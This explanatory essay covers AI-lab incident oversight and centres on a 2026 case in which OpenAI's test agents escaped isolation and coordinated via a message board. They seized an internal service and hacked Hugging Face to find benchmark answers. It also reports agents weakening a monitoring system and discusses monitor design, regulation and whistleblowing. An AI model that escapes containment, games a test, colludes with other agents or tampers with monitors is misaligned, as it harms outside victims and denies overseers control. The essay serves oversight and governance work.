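- It can have an AI model read everything first. If the model clears 90% of the alerts, 14 reviewers can read the remaining 500. If it wrongly clears one real alert in five, people still see four of the five, far more than the 20 reviewers did by reading at random. Staff should also read a sample of what the model cleared, since it may share blind spots with the agents it watches.
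- It can pause the agent automatically on the gravest alerts. Twenty half-hour pauses a day cost ten hours of an agent's work, which is cheap compared with stolen weights.
- It can make the detector less sensitive. This is the easiest option and the most dangerous, because nobody sees the alerts that no longer appear.

On 3 August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, quoting press reports that its tests, often several at once, produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The reports attributed this claim to four people familiar with OpenAI's practices. It is second-hand and the sources are anonymous, but it fits what OpenAI later disclosed.

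### Who knew what before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Two models took part, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

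OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Its timeline shows that several people saw signs of trouble well before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team noticed an agent exchanging notes with others through a shared internal service, and some forbidden internet access | Agents went on misusing the service |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to the hacking test and the agents' message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
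| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it with tighter limits |
| 7 July | Staff had the repaired service running | Hacking tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again the next day |
| 11–13 July | No alert led staff to the attack | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
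| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | Staff investigated, found the link to Hugging Face, stopped the test and told the company |

Even then, OpenAI learned the truth partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI staff had asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found during their investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

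Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failure to act is more instructive because better detectors would not have prevented it. The responders of 27 June, who were one or two levels below the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents, knew about the message board. According to OpenAI, neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to those leaders more than a week later.

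At the time of the June decision, the staff on call were watching a hacking test, so an alert about network scanning may have seemed normal. But the agents' task did not include scanning OpenAI's own network. If a written statement had listed the systems the agents were allowed to access, the scanning would have been a clear breach rather than a matter of judgement, and the person on call would have had a reason to stop the run at once.

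Before the restart on 7 July, OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the service's maker. But it resumed within two days of learning that agents had seized control of an internal system, and before its leaders understood that the agents were cooperating. The repair did not change what the agents were trying to do, and they found a different route.

Better quality control of the test might also have helped. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them, or limiting how long an agent could keep trying, would have taken away much of the pressure on agents to look for answers elsewhere.

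### What was unwatched, and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but it used them mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff. It monitored research tests less, although they ran with fewer safeguards. The company says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face's systems.

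That estimate deserves some caution, since OpenAI improved its monitors after it knew what to look for. It also assumes that the people who got the alert would have acted on it, and alerts had reached people on 27 June and 5 July without preventing the attack. For this reason the new rules on who must act are at least as important as the new monitors:

- OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts summon someone at any hour.
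- The people summoned may end the experiment themselves.
- If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- The company is building tools to stop every test of one kind at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody responds.
- It is defining which behaviours staff must escalate, and who decides on pausing work, isolating systems, telling affected parties and restarting.

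Under the third rule, someone now needs a reason to let the test continue, whereas in June someone needed a reason to stop it. The promise to clarify who decides suggests that this was unclear before the attack.

The rule will disrupt research if the monitors raise many false alarms. Suppose 40 severe alerts arrive each day and staff fail to resolve four of them in time. The company then pauses four experiments a day, nearly all of them unnecessarily, and researchers will press managers to raise the threshold for an alert. The board should therefore see how often the company changes that threshold and who asked for each change.

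Outsiders know least about the most important decisions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) also notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI chose this period. The investigation covers in detail how about 1,200 agents behaved, but it leaves out the team that noticed something in May and the advice of 27 June. The public has only OpenAI's account of both. Unless investigators can ask why nobody stopped the test, they can't tell whether the new rules address the reason.

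The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR is mainly interested in why the models acted as they did, but the same investigators could also examine what influenced the staff, provided the company doesn't choose the dates.

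### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The suit relies on the state's consumer protection law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with the public's safety or rights. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

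The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them, TheWrap reports. Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", in a statement quoted by Reuters. He also says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered his office's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

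OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort since July, and that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He added that the company would continue to work with the attorney general's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

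The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without a definition of what counts as a case. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company also counts more than 80 cases, but his tally covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together. One count may include every forbidden web request and another only break-ins. A company that logs every small breach will look worse than one that logs few. If regulators judge developers by the raw number, managers will have a reason to record less, which would weaken monitoring. The share of cases that a developer's own staff found, and how quickly they stopped them, would be fairer measures.

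It is undisputed that the tests resumed on 7 July, after repairs, as OpenAI wrote in its own report. The suit is about whether a careful company would have resumed them, and whether OpenAI's public statements on safety matched what its staff knew.

### Who may change a monitor

OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that its AI agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during routine coding tasks earlier that month, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

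Companies should therefore treat a monitor as they treat the approval system. The agents it watches and the engineers whose work it may interrupt should not be able to edit the monitor, its alert rules or its logs. A separate security team should own it, and changes should need approval from two people outside the project concerned. This protects the monitor against an agent's misreading of an instruction, a tired engineer's mistake and deliberate tampering by an insider.

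A monitor can stop working without its owner noticing, because a lack of alerts may mean either that nothing has happened or that the monitor has failed. To detect failures, a company can have a separate program create a harmless test event every hour and call someone if no alert follows within five minutes. A failure then goes unnoticed for at most about 65 minutes, provided the test event triggers the same rules as a real one.

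### The joint practices of October 2026

Four days before that disclosure, NIST and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. The title, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, uses "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order prescribes for AI in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

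National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the document's two main definitions. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss falls short of a control incident but presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The forbidden internet access that OpenAI's team noticed in May was probably an incident, and certainly at least a near-miss. If an outsider hides commands in a document and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it does not count.

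Most of the organisational advice concerns decisions that a company should make before anything goes wrong:

- Assess the risks before a training run, test or release, and start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. One assessment can cover several runs.
- Score incidents by severity, hold drills, give outsiders a way to report problems, and have independent auditors examine the controls.
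- Define what each agent may do and which systems it may touch, and keep agents away from monitors and logs.
- Decide in advance when to shut agents down, including when a monitor fails or something tampers with it.
- Preserve the evidence after an incident, and have people verify the key facts.
- Before restarting, confirm that the monitors and shutdown tools work and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. Record who accepted the remaining risk.
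- Tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised, even if they were not the final target.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the agencies want companies to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

The advice on restarting applies directly to 7 July. A senior leader required to accept the risk in writing would have had to ask what the agents had been doing, and might have learned about the message board. Replaying the earlier incident would have helped less, because the agents used a new route and the replay would have confirmed only that the old one was closed.

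Leaders who say they are "satisfied" with a risk may have applied a high standard or no standard at all. An auditor can check that someone signed the assessment, but not whether their judgment was right. The practices are also voluntary, though National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. It advises companies to consider running their investigations under a lawyer's direction to keep the results confidential in court. This is sensible for a defendant, but it could keep the most useful findings from auditors and from other developers with the same weakness.

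TechRadar's contributor, whose company sells security services, objects that the document addresses the organisations that train and test agents but not those that agents attack. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 cases that the four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He says that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. The practices ask developers to notify victims, but because that notice can come late, victims also need their own logs.

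### What a board has to do

Boards leave reading alerts to others. Their task is to make sure that a working escalation process exists, that serious cases reach them, and that someone is accountable for the response.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's main companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have made part of board oversight a legal duty. In *Caremark* (1996), the state's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them whether the company is obeying the law. Later rulings added that directors must not consciously ignore the warnings it produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed deaths from contaminated ice cream, the state's Supreme Court applied the duty to food safety, which it called "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

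The court's 2021 ruling on Boeing shows what a missing system looks like. Shareholders sued the directors after the two crashes of the 737 MAX. The judge, Morgan Zurn, had to take their factual claims as true at that stage, and found them strong enough for the case to continue:

- No committee of the board had responsibility for aircraft safety.
- The board set no regular time to discuss it.
- No rule required managers to send the board regular safety reports, so it heard what managers decided to pass on.
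- Employees' complaints about safety had no reliable route to the board.
- After the first crash, the directors accepted managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe and did not promptly investigate for themselves.

The directors settled for $237.5 million, paid by insurers, so no court decided whether they had broken their duty. The list is still a good test for an AI developer. Directors could ask when they last received a report on losses of control, who wrote it, and whether that person could have left out bad news unnoticed.

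The duty is easy to meet, because shareholders have to show bad faith, which is far more than carelessness. A board that receives a routine safety report every quarter and trusts it will usually be safe from a lawsuit, even if the report is wrong. The duty also mainly concerns breaches of law, and courts rarely punish directors for taking business risks. SB 53 may extend the duty's reach at AI developers, because a company that breaks its own published safety framework now breaks Californian law. Directors who never ask whether staff follow the framework would be harder to defend than they were before 2026.

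### The bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has two safety bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff from across the company, assesses what models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security independently of management. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

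The committee's powers come partly from agreements that OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an item in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks that relays a POLITICO report, says California's agreement is binding and requires a committee to review each model's safety and security. Delaware's attorney general said when announcing the agreement that the committee could require safeguards, including halting a model's release.

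That is a real power, but it applies to releases. The model that did most to break into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A committee that meets to approve launches could have done its job that summer without discussing the model. To cover this case, the committee also needs a say in which tests may run with reduced safeguards, and a rule that any loss of control must be reported to it within a day or two. OpenAI says its repairs after the incident went through its established safety governance.

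Since 2023, Anthropic's safety framework has made a named executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring that the company follows it. Under the October 2024 version, which has since been replaced, that officer and the chief executive decided whether to release a model whose abilities called for stronger safeguards. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and with the trust that elects most of the company's directors. Directors who receive the evidence beforehand can object, and they can replace the chief executive. But informing directors is a weaker check than requiring them to decide, because a release can go ahead if they say nothing.

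### Reports from staff as a means of detection

Employees notice things that logs don't record, such as a manager telling testers to stop asking questions, or a test that everyone knows is too easy. They can also recognise a new kind of problem before anyone has written a rule to detect it. A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' notes in May, before the security tools raised an alarm in June.

Staff reports and automatic alerts both need someone who will receive them, judge them and be able to stop the work. If nobody handles one, the board has to learn of it. Unlike alerts, staff reports also depend on people who may be afraid to make them.

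Suppose six people see the same problem, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. If the company then punishes someone for an unwelcome report and each person's chance drops to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The real figures are probably lower, since colleagues share the same fears and each may assume that someone else has already reported the problem. A single act of retaliation can therefore prevent most reports, and the company will not notice that they are missing.

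In August, the 15 attorneys general demanded that OpenAI protect staff from any adverse action for lawful whistleblowing and preserve all complaints and recommendations about safeguards for model testing, including requests for more human monitoring.

### SB 53 and the limits of secrecy

California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that SB 53 has been breached, the developer may not punish them for reporting it or use a contract or policy to prevent the report. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and certain colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

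Large developers must also run an internal channel through which staff can report concerns anonymously. They must give the person who reported a concern a monthly update on what they are doing about it, and inform officers and directors of such reports at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not inform that person of it.

Quarterly summaries can reach directors too late. Agents at OpenAI first used the shared service to reach the internet on 26 May, and the attack on Hugging Face began 46 days later. If an employee had reported the internet access the same day and directors had received a summary every 91 days, the chance of a summary arriving before the attack would have been about one in two. A company can avoid this delay by sending reports of severe problems to the board's safety committee immediately.

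SB 53's protection also has gaps. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who saw agents passing notes in May could hardly have claimed to foresee harm on that scale, though she might have argued that the company was breaking its framework. An engineer who works on products and happens to find a danger may not count as a covered employee, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The law also does not list journalists, outside researchers or the public among those staff may report to.

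Developers have good reasons to forbid staff from revealing model weights, customers' data or unrepaired flaws in a safeguard, but the same rules can also hide misconduct. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after the press revealed them.

The boundary matters most when a company dismisses people, as OpenAI did with three researchers in October 2026. Such a dismissal can be punishment for raising a safety concern or ordinary enforcement of a confidentiality rule, and an outsider can't tell which from the dismissal alone. The answer depends on what the employees disclosed and to whom, whether they had first used the internal channel, and whether the company had dismissed others who leaked equally sensitive material that didn't harm its reputation. Under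 SB 53, once employees show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Monitoring can discourage reports, because the logs that show an agent opening the wrong file also show which employee read an incident record the night before a complaint reached the attorney general. A developer that wants its staff to speak up should run the anonymous channel outside the systems its security team monitors, and require approval from someone independent of management before anyone searches the logs for the source of a report.
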